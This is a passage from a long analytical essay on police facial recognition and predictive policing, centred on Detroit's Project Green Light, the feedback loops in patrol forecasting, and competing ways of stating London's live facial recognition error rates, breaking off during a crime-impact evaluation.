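# Police facial recognition and predictive policing: how officials and communities judge the same programmes

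## The technologies, the Detroit programme and what legitimacy means

Police forces in the United States, Britain and many other countries use software to identify people from their faces, to watch large camera networks from one room, and to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Mayors, police chiefs and vendors present these systems as safety tools. People who live and work in view of the cameras often judge the systems by other standards, including how the police have treated them in the past.

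Detroit, a majority-Black city in Michigan, has argued about police surveillance for a decade. Under its main programme, Project Green Light, which began in January 2016, businesses pay for cameras and a flashing green light, and the police receive the video feeds. The City of Detroit calls it the "first public-private-community partnership of its kind" (*Project Green Light Detroit*). In *Liberty and Security in an Austere City* (2025), the sociologist Stefan Treffers reports that activists and researchers see it as racialised surveillance of Black and brown residents, paid for with money that could have gone to water, housing and schools. Kevin Hayes, who owns a participating restaurant with his siblings, told The Hub Detroit that customers who see the green light "feel more secure" (*The New Emerald City*).

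Sometimes one person holds both views. Michael Peterson II runs the city's Community Violence Intervention programme. In remarks that the local news outlet BridgeDetroit published in April 2026, he called reliance on facial recognition to solve crimes lazy, "unhealthy and harmful", but also said nobody can deny that some of the tools are helpful.

### How facial recognition works

Detroit's public schools check a visitor's face against the photograph on the visitor's identity card. This one-to-one matching is fairly easy. When a detective tries to identify a stranger from a picture, the problem is harder because the software must compare one face with hundreds of thousands or millions of others. Biometric Update, in *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, points out that people often confuse this one-to-many matching with one-to-one matching.

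In retrospective facial recognition the police start from a still image after the event. A search runs roughly like this:

1. An investigator takes a frame from a video, the "probe" image, and submits it.
2. The software finds the face in the frame and turns it into a template, a long list of numbers. Engineers train the software so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones.
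3. The software compares the probe's template with the template of every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It returns either every photograph above a set score, the threshold, or simply the highest-scoring few.
5. A human analyst compares the candidates with the probe by eye and either rejects them all or passes one on as a lead.

A high threshold produces fewer false matches (results that link a face to the wrong person) but misses more true ones, and a low threshold does the reverse. The score measures how alike two faces are, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95 percent chance that they belong to the same person. A system that returns the few highest-scoring faces will return somebody even when the person in the video is not in the database. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, explain that larger fingerprint and DNA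 databases contain more near-identical records from different people. The same reasoning applies to faces.

Database size therefore matters a lot in Detroit. The city's own software searched about 500,000 mug shots, according to *America Under Watch*, a critical 2019 report from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law. Assistant Chief David LeValley stressed the restriction to mug shots when the council renewed the software contract, as WCMU reported in *Use of facial recognition approved by City of Detroit* (2020). But the department's intelligence unit could also search the state police's photo network, which held nearly 50 million images by 2019, including driver's licence photographs, according to WKAR's *Michigan State Police Facial Image Database Grows* (2019). Most adults in Michigan are in that network, including people the police have never arrested.

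Under the policy that Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners approved in 2019, officers may run facial recognition searches only in cases of suspected violent crime or home invasion. An analyst must verify any match, a supervisor must approve it, and the match can never be the sole ground for an arrest. A 2024 settlement over a wrongful arrest tightened these rules. In its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026), the Detroit Police Department counts a search as successful if it produces an "investigative lead developed", a much lower standard than identifying someone.

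Live facial recognition uses the same templates and scores, but it checks many faces against a list that may be short. The police load a watchlist of the faces they are looking for. Cameras scan everyone who walks past, and the software compares each face with the list and alerts an officer when a score clears the threshold. With so many faces scanned, even a low error rate can make most alerts wrong. Suppose a system wrongly raises an alert for one face in 10,000, and 50,000 people pass the camera in a day. It will produce about five false alerts. If two people on the watchlist also pass and the system catches both, five of the day's seven alerts are wrong, even though the software raised no alert for about 99.99 percent of the people who weren't on the watchlist. An officer on the street has seconds to judge whether an alert is correct, while an analyst with a still image can take an afternoon.

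### How crime prediction works, and how it can feed on itself

Place-based prediction forecasts where crime is likely, so that commanders can direct patrols. Attempts to find crime hotspots go back to the 1930s, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026). PredPol, an American company, sold the best-known modern version. Its algorithm came out of earthquake research, where one shock temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. The program divides a city into grid squares and uses the type, place and time of recorded crimes to predict the next day's crime rate in each square. Police then pay extra attention to the squares with the highest predicted rates.

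Person-based prediction scores individuals by their estimated risk of committing or suffering violence. It brings police to a particular person's home, rather than bringing more patrols to everyone on a block as a place-based forecast does. Chicago's police kept a list of people scored this way, called the Strategic Subject List or "heat list". In late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the South Side, unannounced to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record and did not know about the list until the visit, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016).

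PredPol defended itself against charges of bias by saying that its algorithm uses no data on race. In a statement quoted by The Markup (2021), the company said this "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems. The main reply to this defence concerns the records that go into the software.

Two districts, North and South, each have 100 street drug dealing offences a month. For historical reasons, the police send six of their ten patrols to North and four to South. Each patrol comes across five offences a month, so the records show 30 offences in North and 20 in South. From these records, the software ranks North higher, and the police move one patrol there from South. They repeat this every month.

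| Month | Patrols (North / South) | Actual offences | Recorded offences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 / 4 | 100 / 100 | 30 / 20 |
| 2 | 7 / 3 | 100 / 100 | 35 / 15 |
| 3 | 8 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 40 / 10 |
| 4 | 9 / 1 | 100 / 100 | 45 / 5 |
| 5 | 10 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 50 / 0 |

The gap grows even though nobody has falsified anything and the data don't include race. The citywide total stays at 50 throughout, so it doesn't reveal the change. Dividing patrols in proportion to the records instead would stop the gap from growing but would never close it, because a six-to-four split of patrols keeps producing a six-to-four split of records.

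Kristian Lum and William Isaac made this argument in *To predict and serve?* (2016) and tested it on real records from Oakland, California. To estimate drug crime without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have subjected Black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. When they assumed that extra patrols would find 20 percent more crime wherever they went, the predicted gap between targeted and untargeted squares widened over time, as in the table.

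Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, supplied a mathematical model. Imagine an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two districts, A and B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back, and if they discover a crime they add another ball of the same colour. Write *n* for the number of balls of a colour and λ for the chance of finding crime on a visit. The expected ratio of new A balls to new B balls is then

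(*n*<sub>A</sub> / *n*<sub>B</sub>) × (λ<sub>A</sub> / λ<sub>B</sub>)

The first factor is what the police already believed about crime, and the second is the true crime rate. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the urn settles at a split that depends on its starting contents and early luck, and more data does not move it towards an even split. If police find crime on 11 percent of visits to A and 10 percent of visits to B, the urn eventually fills almost entirely with A's colour, and nearly all the patrols go to A. Including crimes that residents report weakens this effect but does not remove it. The proposed fix is to discard some discovered crimes before they reach the software, and to discard more in the district that police visit more, which cancels the first factor.

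It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Lum and Isaac did not examine predictions that any police force had used, and critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. HRDAG, the human rights research group behind the study, published Lum's reply in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She wrote that they had chosen drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check, and that the argument applies to any records with uneven coverage. That seems logically sound, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for crimes such as burglary, which victims mostly report.

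*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and found the feedback loop also occurs in conventional hotspot policing, the method the software replaces. The predictive software was fairer on average over that period, and more accurate, but its bias grew faster. In some runs the surplus patrols went to white neighbourhoods. The loop is a real hazard of steering patrols by records that patrols help to create, but which neighbourhood is over-policed has to be checked city by city.

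### Project Green Light

Project Green Light is a camera programme that does not need prediction software, but it does rest on a hotspot argument. *A Critical Summary of Detroit's Project Green Light and its Greater Context* (Urban, Yesh-Brochstein and colleagues, 2019), written for a community group that opposes the programme's expansion, reports a police captain's explanation that a quarter of Detroit's violent crime was happening within 500 feet of petrol stations. The programme began at eight petrol stations. At the launch, Mayor Mike Duggan looked forward to sending pictures from a crime scene straight to the nearest patrol car, which he called "real-time crime prevention" (Tinsley, *Detroit Launches Tech Project Aiming to Reduce Crime at Gas Stations*, 2016).

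The owner pays for nearly everything on site. The undated *Project Green Light FAQ* lists the cameras at $4,000 to $6,000 to buy, or $130 to $180 a month to lease, plus installation. The green light costs another $400 to $500, and the required signs cost $400 to $650. Owners cannot connect their existing cameras. They must also light the whole property well and keep a fast internet connection, according to the City of Detroit's *Project Green Light* page. Grants have helped some businesses with the cost.

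*Project Greenlight Detroit* (Circo, Werdlow Rogers and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation by Michigan State University, describes the next steps. A police video specialist surveys the site with the owner and the installer, and they choose camera angles that avoid looking into people's homes. After an audit, the police connect the feed to the real-time crime centre, a control room where officers and analysts watch and search video around the clock. The green light goes up only after the feed is connected. In return, emergency calls from the site get "priority one" treatment, and officers make a point of driving past; the police estimated more than 40,000 such visits a year. Owners who fail to keep up the required standards get help, then warnings, then a hearing. By November 2020 the city had removed about 41 sites.

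"Real-time" means that the police can look at a camera's feed at any moment, and a call from the site prompts them to, but for most of the day probably nobody is watching a given camera. In 2020 the centre had about 3,000 Green Light cameras to monitor. The agreement that owners sign does not oblige the police to watch at all times, as Urban and colleagues point out, and in 2018 officials spoke of one "virtual patrol" of each site a day. Owners must still call 911 in an emergency.

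The programme still grew fast, though more slowly at first than Duggan had hoped. The target was 200 businesses by the end of 2016, but the mayor switched on the hundredth light a year after the launch, as the Michigan Chronicle reported in *Project Green Light celebrates opening of 100th location*. Another 138 sites joined in 2017, 235 in 2018 and 204 in 2019, and by early 2024 there were more than 900. The mix of participants also changed, and by 2020 a quarter were service organisations such as churches and non-profits, and 13 percent were blocks of flats. Some clinics and schools had joined too. A tenant whose building joins cannot avoid the programme as easily as a customer who can choose another petrol station.

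Facial recognition came later, under a separate contract. In July 2017 the city agreed to pay DataWorks Plus $1,045,843 over three years. The Center on Privacy & Technology showed from the contract documents that the purchase covered retrospective searches, a mobile app for officers, and software that could scan at least 100 live video feeds at once, intended for use with Green Light cameras. Neither the signs at the sites nor the agreements that owners signed mentioned any of this. City officials called the Center's report "completely false and misleading" and said that they did not use live recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit officials deny police use real-time facial recognition with city surveillance network*. The two accounts conflict less than the tone suggests, because the Center documented what the city bought, while officials were denying that the police used it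 for live recognition.

The 2019 policy then banned searches on live streams and on mobile devices. The police made 100 retrospective searches in 2023 and nine in 2025. They told BridgeDetroit that they have spent nothing on facial recognition software since 2022, and they now have an agreement under which the state police can run searches for them. The camera programme has grown while face searches have declined, and an opinion about "Project Green Light" may be about either the cameras or the searches.

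### Frames, legitimacy and procedural justice

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition of framing in a 1993 essay. Framing an issue means selecting some parts of it and making them prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. For the city, the problem is violence around late-night businesses, the cause is that offenders expect to get away with it, and the remedy is cameras and a quick police response. Urban and colleagues start from the same violence, but they trace it to decades of disinvestment and propose spending on housing, education and affordable water. They see the cameras as a further harm to people the city has already failed. Better crime statistics alone could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which facts are relevant.

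Legitimacy is the belief that the police have the right to use their power and ought to be obeyed, which differs from approval of a particular tool. A resident may want a camera outside the corner shop and still think the police have no moral right to be obeyed, while a firm supporter of the police may think facial recognition is a waste of money. The psychologist Tom Tyler made legitimacy central to research on policing with *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents. He found that people's sense of legitimacy depended heavily on procedural justice, meaning fairness in how the authorities make decisions and treat people, as distinct from fairness of results. Procedural justice usually includes a chance to give one's side, neutral decisions, respectful treatment and honest motives. People who lost out could still accept the authority's right to decide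 if they thought the process was fair.

This account is based on encounters between people, so it is hard to apply to the technologies. Someone whose licence photograph comes up in a search does not know about the search and has no chance to respond. The Green Light agreement binds the owner and the police, and the customers on camera have no part in it. Residents in Detroit, Los Angeles and Charlotte told researchers that they wanted to be seen and heard but not to feel watched, which is close to Tyler's point.

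The criminologists Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe argued in 2012 that Tyler's approach leaves out half of the relationship. They saw legitimacy as a continuing exchange in which those in power claim the right to rule, the people they govern accept, dispute or put up with the claim, and those in power adjust their next claim in response. They also held that people judge these claims not only on procedure but also on whether the police keep to the law, share out protection and burdens fairly, and deal with crime effectively.

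On this view, the 2016 launch speeches were a first claim to legitimacy, and the 2019 policy, which Police Chief James Craig proposed amid intense public criticism, was a revised one. The exchange also takes place inside the institutions. Victoria Camille, who sits on the board that oversees Detroit's police, told BridgeDetroit that residents usually know who committed a crime, and that with good relationships between police and neighbourhoods "we're all walking facial recognition".

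## Sponsors' own documents: how the programmes are presented

Sponsors, meaning anyone who proposes, runs or sells a police technology, produce many speeches, contracts, press releases and signs. These documents are good evidence of what a sponsor wanted people to believe, but much weaker evidence that it was true. Their dates also let readers compare what officials told the public with what they had already bought.

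### What Detroit promised

Detroit's police were promoting the idea well before January 2016. Treffers traces it to a 2014 pilot, which officials sometimes called "Lighthouse II" after Project Lighthouse, a downtown scheme that linked private companies' cameras to the police. The neighbourhoods lacked the wealthy property firms that could pay for cameras downtown, and police stations there had been closing. Chief James Craig later told the Board of Police Commissioners that he had wanted to create "safe havens" in the neighbourhoods, starting with clean, welcoming petrol stations.

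In 2014, one of Craig's officers explained to the board why the programme was needed. The officer cited a widely seen video of a veteran being carjacked at a petrol station, where nobody had called 911. Staff at participating stations would call 911 in such cases and let local people use the toilets. The programme mainly offered people somewhere to go at night.

By the official launch, the emphasis had moved to crime. The city called the programme the "next generation of violence reduction", and Craig said Detroit was about to do something "not being done anywhere". Officers in the new real-time crime centre would use cameras to make "virtual patrols". In the partnership agreement, the city describes the programme as "first of its kind" and says its purpose is to revitalise local businesses and help them grow.

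The claim that Detroit's programme was the "first of its kind" is about half true. A station owner who helped develop the pilot said they had taken the downtown project and moved it out to the neighbourhoods. Treffers does find the funding unusual, because governments paid for most earlier camera networks of this sort, whereas Detroit's grew largely with money from the businesses and organisations that joined.

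Owners liked the promise of a faster, "priority one" response to their emergency calls, but other residents could reasonably ask whose calls would then wait. The police had to explain that a call from a Green Light site would not go ahead of a shooting or an active robbery elsewhere, a sensible rule that makes the benefit smaller than "priority one" suggests.

Officials were confident early on that the programme deterred crime. When the hundredth site joined, Mayor Mike Duggan said there was no question that the programme had played a significant role in reducing carjackings. About two years in, the police were citing a 40 percent fall in violent crime at the first eight sites. They also cited an 11 percent fall in 2017 across 200 sites, against 7 percent in the rest of the city. Only the 2017 figure comes with a comparison, and the difference that might be due to the programme is four percentage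 points. These figures came from the police, years before the first independent evaluation, and researchers objected at the time that the samples were too small and the periods too short.

The city relied on business owners to support its claim that the programme was good for business. Nasser Beydoun, who paid $6,000 to connect his petrol station in early 2016, told Einhorn and Schuppe (*A battle over high-tech crime-fighting*) that crime there had fallen and revenue had risen. Moussa Bazzi, who owns three stations on the east side, said customers felt safer when they saw the green light. Both men knew their own stations well, but they had also paid for the cameras, which may have influenced their judgement.

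Craig told the board in January 2016 that petrol stations with dirt, loitering or drug dealing would not meet the criteria for a Green Light location. Treffers found no explicit requirement about appearance in the agreement, though the police have threatened to remove sites that fell short. An owner who read only the agreement would have thought he was buying cameras and lights, without realising that he was also taking on a share of the policing of his own forecourt.

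### What Detroit left out

Summit Medical Center, a women's health clinic, joined the programme in December 2016. The sign on its wall tells passers-by that the police can view the cameras. In 2019, the Center on Privacy & Technology found no reference to facial recognition in the programme's signs, agreements, website or application form. The city did not publish a list of which cameras, if any, were connected to the face software. The Center accepted that a clinic might benefit from deterring crime and getting a quick police response, but said the clinic should have known before it signed that the cameras might also be able to identify its patients.

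The city had not kept the software secret, however. Its call for proposals was dated 30 November 2015, according to the Center. Treffers found in the minutes that on 14 January 2016 police staff told the Board of Police Commissioners they hoped to use facial recognition, among other things, with the petrol-station feeds. The city council approved the purchase in 2017. That October *The Detroit News* reported that the police would add the software to Project Green Light, and around the same time Assistant Chief James White said it wasn't "some super-secret piece of technology".

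An owner who relied on the city's material for prospective partners could not have known about the face searches, although a resident who followed board meetings and the local paper could have. Einhorn and Schuppe write that the early adopters had no reason to expect face searches, because the police bought the software only in 2017. But the date on the call for proposals shows that the city was already looking for the software before the launch, which makes the omission harder to excuse.

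Craig said he had not expected a controversy. He told Einhorn and Schuppe that he didn't take the matter to the oversight board at first because he did not see it as a significant change in practice, and that in 2017 "it was not a national conversation". This is plausible, since San Francisco did not ban police use of the technology until 2019, but it also means the chief decided on the public's behalf that people would not mind.

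Some owners did mind the use of facial recognition. Beydoun also chaired the Arab-American Civil Rights League, one of 12 groups that called for a ban on the technology in Detroit. He was proud that his cameras had once caught a clear image of a shooting suspect. But when asked whether the police should use facial recognition if they had such an image and no name, he thought about it and said no. Bazzi trusted the police not to take it too far. The two men had bought the same product for the same reasons, and the city's documents gave neither of them a choice about facial recognition.

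### Was the Georgetown report false?

The city rejected the Center's report. Craig called its assertions about how Detroit could use the technology "absolutely a lie". In a letter to the researchers, which Biometric Update quotes, he wrote that the police submitted a still image for analysis only when they had reasonable suspicion that someone had committed a crime. The city's spokesman, John Roach, said investigators used the software only after a crime, to identify a suspect from recorded video.

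These are statements about use, so the reply also has to be checked against what the city had bought and what its rules permitted.

DataWorks Plus described the live part of the purchased package as providing "continuous screening and monitoring of live video streams", and neither Craig nor Roach contradicted this in their replies.

The rules were looser than the reply implied. For about a year after the purchase, the department had none. In May 2018 a city lawyer told the Center on Privacy & Technology that the police were still writing them. Under the policy that took effect on 1 July 2018, the department could connect the system to "any interface that performs live video", including drones and body-worn cameras. A separate directive, dated December 2018 but made public only shortly before the Center's report, dealt with facial recognition as an investigative tool and did not seem to cover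 live video. When Roach said that officers worked only from stills, he was describing a practice that the department could have changed without breaking its July 2018 policy.

The evidence better supports the city's account of how the software was actually used. Craig said the police had used it about 500 times in two years, always on stills or photographs. That is the department's own count, but *Wired* also reported that the live function was not in use, and the Center had no example of a live scan. The Center said in a footnote that it was unclear if or when the live component had started working, but its main text was less careful. In the passage about the clinic, it wrote that with such a system "all people caught on camera" are scanned, which a reader could easily take as a description of what was happening in Detroit at the time.

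Craig then told Einhorn and Schuppe that he had originally planned to use live scanning in rare cases, to search for a particular person during a credible terrorist threat, but had dropped the idea because of public opposition. As far as anyone has shown, the city was right that its officers were not scanning live video, but it was wrong to call the report completely false, because the Center's findings about the contract, the policy and the partners' paperwork all stand.

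In the same months Craig also defended the technology in a more unusual way, by agreeing with his critics about the software. He invited them to tour the real-time crime centre, where an analyst showed visitors how he had worked on a convenience-store shooting. The search returned 170 possible matches. The first looked nothing like the suspect, and neither did the next dozen. The analyst picked out a likelier face further down, then compared it with other photographs and with the man's Facebook page, where he wore a similar sweatshirt. Craig argued that the computer's answer is "only where it begins". This is more candid than most publicity for the technology, but it makes the result depend entirely on the analyst's judgement, and visitors on a tour see only a case that the police have chosen.

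Chicago's statements raise a similar problem. In a 2013 progress report obtained by the Center on Privacy & Technology, the Chicago police told the federal Department of Homeland Security, which had given them a grant, that their video software could already perform "face capture and match" on several streams at once. On 10 November 2016 the police wrote to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois that they did not use facial recognition in real time. On the same day, DataWorks Plus agreed to maintain the real-time software it had supplied for them.

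Both of Chicago's statements may be true, since a force can own a working system and leave it off. But Chicago told its funder what the system could do, and told the civil liberties group about its restraint in using it. The fullest description of the Chicago system that the Center found was in DataWorks Plus's bid for the Detroit contract, which described nearly 20,000 street, transit and other cameras. The company had reason to make its earlier work sound impressive, so the bid is better evidence of what the system was built to do than of what officers did with it.

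### Objectivity as a selling point

Sponsors of crime prediction have promoted forecasts as free of an officer's prejudices, whereas the appeal of cameras is that they show what happens. PredPol, for example, defended its software by saying that it used no data on race.

The statement appears to be accurate, but Lum and Isaac's Oakland simulation showed that patrols can still be lopsided. It works as publicity because most people think of bias as a person or program using information about race, and the problem with police records takes longer to explain.

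The Los Angeles Police Department was PredPol's best-known customer, and it also ran its own programme, Operation LASER, which combined hotspot maps with a points system for individuals. A 2012 account by the department's research partners and some of its officers compared the programme to laser surgery, in which a trained doctor uses modern technology to remove a tumour. The comparison suggests that the programme is precise and that its targets have been correctly identified. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork in the department, reported in *Big Data Surveillance* (2017) that people gained points for things such as gang membership and violent offences on their record, and one further point for every contact with the police. The same formula applied to everybody, but the scores depended partly on officers' decisions about whom to stop. An officer who stopped someone on a hunch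 raised that person's score, and the higher score gave other officers a reason to stop the same person again.

Chicago presented its heat list partly as a way to protect the people on it. When the city published an anonymised version of the data online in 2017, it said the score, which ran from 0 to 500, reflected a person's probability of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The city listed eight factors used to calculate it, including age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, gang affiliation, and the number of times a person had been shot. It said race and sex were not used.

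This was more than PredPol's customers usually disclosed, and it is detailed enough to dispute. Being shot raised a person's score, and so did being arrested for drugs, which depends heavily on where the police patrol. Because victims and offenders were scored on the same scale, nobody could tell from the number alone whether the city thought a man was a threat to others or at risk himself. In publicity the police could stress the risk to him, but the commander who visited Robert McDaniel had come to warn him about his own conduct.

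### London's two error rates

Publicity for live facial recognition relies on the error rate, for which sponsors and critics have produced very different values from the same events. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 18 of the 20 and raises 17 false alerts, making 35 alerts in all. The false alerts are 0.017 percent of the faces scanned (17 ÷ 100,000) and 49 percent of the alerts (17 ÷ 35).

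Both calculations are legitimate. The share of faces measures how likely the system is to flag the wrong person on one walk past the camera. The share of alerts measures how often an alert flags an innocent person, and so how much an officer should trust it. The share of faces is attractive to a police force because it falls whenever more people walk by. By this measure, a van outside a busy station will have a lower error rate than the same van on a quiet street with the same number of people on the watchlist and the same number of mistakes.

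The Metropolitan Police disputed the findings of a study it had commissioned from the University of Essex on its early facial recognition trials in London. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, covered six trials between June 2018 and February 2019. The system made 42 matches, and the researchers could count only eight as correct with "absolute confidence", leaving 34 (81 percent) that they could not, as Davies (2019) reported for ABC News. The force put its error rate for the same trials at 0.1 percent, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. Its deputy assistant commissioner, Duncan Ball, complained of the study's "negative and unbalanced tone".

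Verdict explained at the time that the police had divided the number of wrong matches by the number of people scanned, while the researchers had divided it by the number of matches. The two figures are consistent if the cameras scanned roughly 34,000 faces. The 81 percent figure is best read as an upper limit, because officers rejected 16 of the 42 matches straight away, according to the Enfield Independent, and a match that nobody follows up cannot be verified. Those rejections also show that the human check worked, at least to the extent that officers did not act on every alert.

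The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a press release for its annual report, gives a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent for September 2024 to September 2025, or ten false alerts from more than three million faces. The 2025 report was still the latest annual report on the force's website in November 2026, but the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* has since given a count of 12 false alerts for "last year".

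The press release doesn't give false alerts as a share of all alerts, but the number of arrests puts an upper limit on it. The deployments led to 962 arrests and produced ten false alerts. If each arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, so at most about 1 percent were false. The South East Londoner calculated this rate, which critics prefer, from deployment records and found that it had fallen from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. The force would still look good if it published this rate, so its preference for the other one is a little odd.

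It still matters whether false alerts are counted as a share of faces scanned or of all alerts. In a trial at London's railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but its arithmetic is easy to check. Although 100 percent of alerts were false, the false alert rate per face scanned was 0.0003 percent, the same rate that the Metropolitan Police advertises.

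| Deployment | False alerts as share of faces scanned | False alerts as share of alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 0.017% | 49% |
| Six London trials, 2018–19 | 0.1% | up to 81% |
| Metropolitan Police, Sept 2024–Sept 2025 | 0.0003% | about 1% at most |
| British Transport Police pilot, 2026 | 0.0003% | 100% |

Neither column includes the people the system missed. In the invented example there were two, but on a real street nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. This matters because a force can usually improve both columns just by raising the threshold. The Metropolitan Police says it uses thresholds of at least 0.6, typically 0.64, and that the National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced between ethnic groups and sexes at those settings. The force repeated the finding in the 2025 press release but left out the settings.

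The press release also left out the race of the ten people. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported from the annual report that eight of them were Black. In the annual report, the force called the sample very small and said that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, and everyone was equally likely to set off a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance about one time in 18. If 40 percent were, it would happen about one time in 80. Ten cases can't establish that the system is biased, but they are not obviously reassuring either.

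In its press release, the force also claimed that 85 percent of Londoners back the use of live facial recognition "to keep them safe". According to the BBC's more precise account, 85 percent of respondents supported using it to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts, and people at risk to themselves. Someone could support all of those uses and still object to a watchlist that included other people. The force said the tool was helping to drive trust, "with 74% of Londoners now trusting the Met". It gave no earlier figure and no comparison between places with and without the cameras, so the release contains no evidence that the cameras affected trust.

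In July 2026, during the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) debate, two members proposed a motion that called the technology "incredibly accurate" and repeated the figures of three million faces and 12 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police also announced in 2026 a 10.5 percent fall in crime in Croydon during a six-month pilot of fixed cameras. Like Detroit's early claims, this figure compares one period with the one before.

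### How Detroit spread the message

Treffers gives the most detailed account of how officials promoted the programme in Detroit. The police ran radio commercials. Precinct commanders and neighbourhood officers visited businesses, sometimes after a crime. They chose which ones to visit using crime reports, emergency calls and risk models. At community meetings, officials asked residents to invite their local shops to join. The electricity company DTE Energy and the cable company Comcast offered help with the cost of lights and cameras.

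Treffers reads this as "responsibilisation", criminologists' term for governments handing private people some of the responsibility for preventing crime. Craig told station owners that taking part was a privilege and appealed to their wish to be good neighbours. The message also implied criticism of owners who stayed out. One community leader told the police board that her group had told businesses that if she saw no green light, she would think the owner didn't care enough about her.

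The city called the programme a "public-private-community partnership", and for at least some owners the community's part was to pressure them to join. In 2017 some residents marched several times on a petrol station on the east side to demand that it join. Craig said the police did not "strong-arm" anyone, and in the same remarks he called it amazing that residents were doing this on their own. A police commissioner urged the public to "push hard" on owners and not to believe that they couldn't afford it.

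Mayor Duggan used the phrase "zone of safety" for places with live cameras and light bright enough to read a magazine by. Treffers also argues that calling the Green Light sites zones of safety makes everywhere else sound dangerous and plays on an old stereotype of Detroit. Critics of the programme go further and accuse the police of fear-mongering, but this seems too simple an account of where the fear came from. Treffers quotes a resident who told the police board in October 2013, before the pilot, that it was time to say "enough is enough" and demand clean, well-lit stations where people could fill up without being threatened. Officials responded to a complaint that residents had already made, and added live video.

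Neither these documents nor the growth in the number of sites can show whether anyone was persuaded. An owner might have joined because he believed the crime figures, because he wanted a quicker response to his 911 calls, or because protesters were on his forecourt. Early on, when Craig was frustrated at how few stations had enrolled, some owners doubted that the police would come when called and felt that officers treated them with disrespect, and a brochure was unlikely to change that.

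People sometimes repeat claims from the publicity. One participant told Treffers that crime goes down by 60 percent once a property joins. The figure may come from the police, who had credited the cameras with a 60 percent reduction in carjackings, but the participant applied it to crime in general. This participant had experienced hardly any crime beyond a few stolen catalytic converters, and seems to have seen the programme as a welcome extra, saying "we'll take it, right?"

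## Outcome evaluations: what the programmes did to crime

A participant told Treffers that crime falls by 60 percent once a property joins. Researchers can check this claim, but comparing a site's crime figures before and after it joined is not enough.

Businesses often join Project Green Light after a period of unusually high crime. Suppose a petrol station that has four robberies in an ordinary year has eight in 2016, joins the programme, and has four in 2017. Robberies would probably have fallen anyway, because a more ordinary year usually follows an exceptionally bad one. Comparing the station with businesses that didn't join doesn't help much, since most of those had less crime to begin with. A matched comparison uses stations in similar neighbourhoods that also had eight robberies in 2016 but did not join. If those stations had five robberies in 2017, the programme prevented about one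 of the four robberies by which the total fell.

Detroit's early sites were not typical businesses, because the police had recruited where crime was high. According to Circo (2018), in *The Effect of Integrated CCTV Camera Systems on Crime in Public Places*, the police captain's figure for crime near petrol stations covered only violent crimes reported between 10 pm and 8 am, a restriction not stated with the figure.

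Police records create another problem, because they contain only the crimes that somebody reports or an officer discovers. A shop owner who has 20 thefts a month might report five. If he joins the programme and thefts fall to 15, he might report eight because he now expects an officer to come. Recorded thefts would then rise by 60 percent even though actual thefts had fallen by 25 percent. Carjackings are a better measure, because victims want their cars back and usually report the crime whether or not there is a green light.

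### The Michigan State evaluation

The fullest study is by Circo and colleagues, who completed it at Michigan State University in December 2020 with federal funding. They compared 623 sites that joined between 2017 and 2019 with 1,136 commercial properties that had not joined but had at least one recorded crime in those years. They counted only crimes on a property or within 10 feet of it.

Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison properties from the change at the programme sites. If recorded crime rises by 0.4 incidents a quarter at the programme sites and by 0.1 at the others, the estimated effect is an increase of 0.3. This works if recorded crime would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the programme. That is doubtful in Detroit, because recorded crime tended to climb at sites just before they joined.

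Circo and colleagues found that joining added 0.26 recorded crimes per site per quarter. Property crime accounted for 0.18 of this and disorder, such as drug offences and minor assaults, for 0.07. This is a large rise, since a typical site recorded about one crime a quarter. They put the total at about 162 extra incidents between 2017 and 2019, but this is 0.26 multiplied by 623 sites. Their data have one observation per site per quarter, so 162 looks like the figure for a single quarter with every site enrolled.

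The estimated effect on violent crime was 0.01, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most groups of sites averaged between 0.1 and 0.2 violent crimes per quarter. The margin of error was small enough that the researchers would probably have noticed a 25 percent fall, but they could easily have missed a 5 percent fall.

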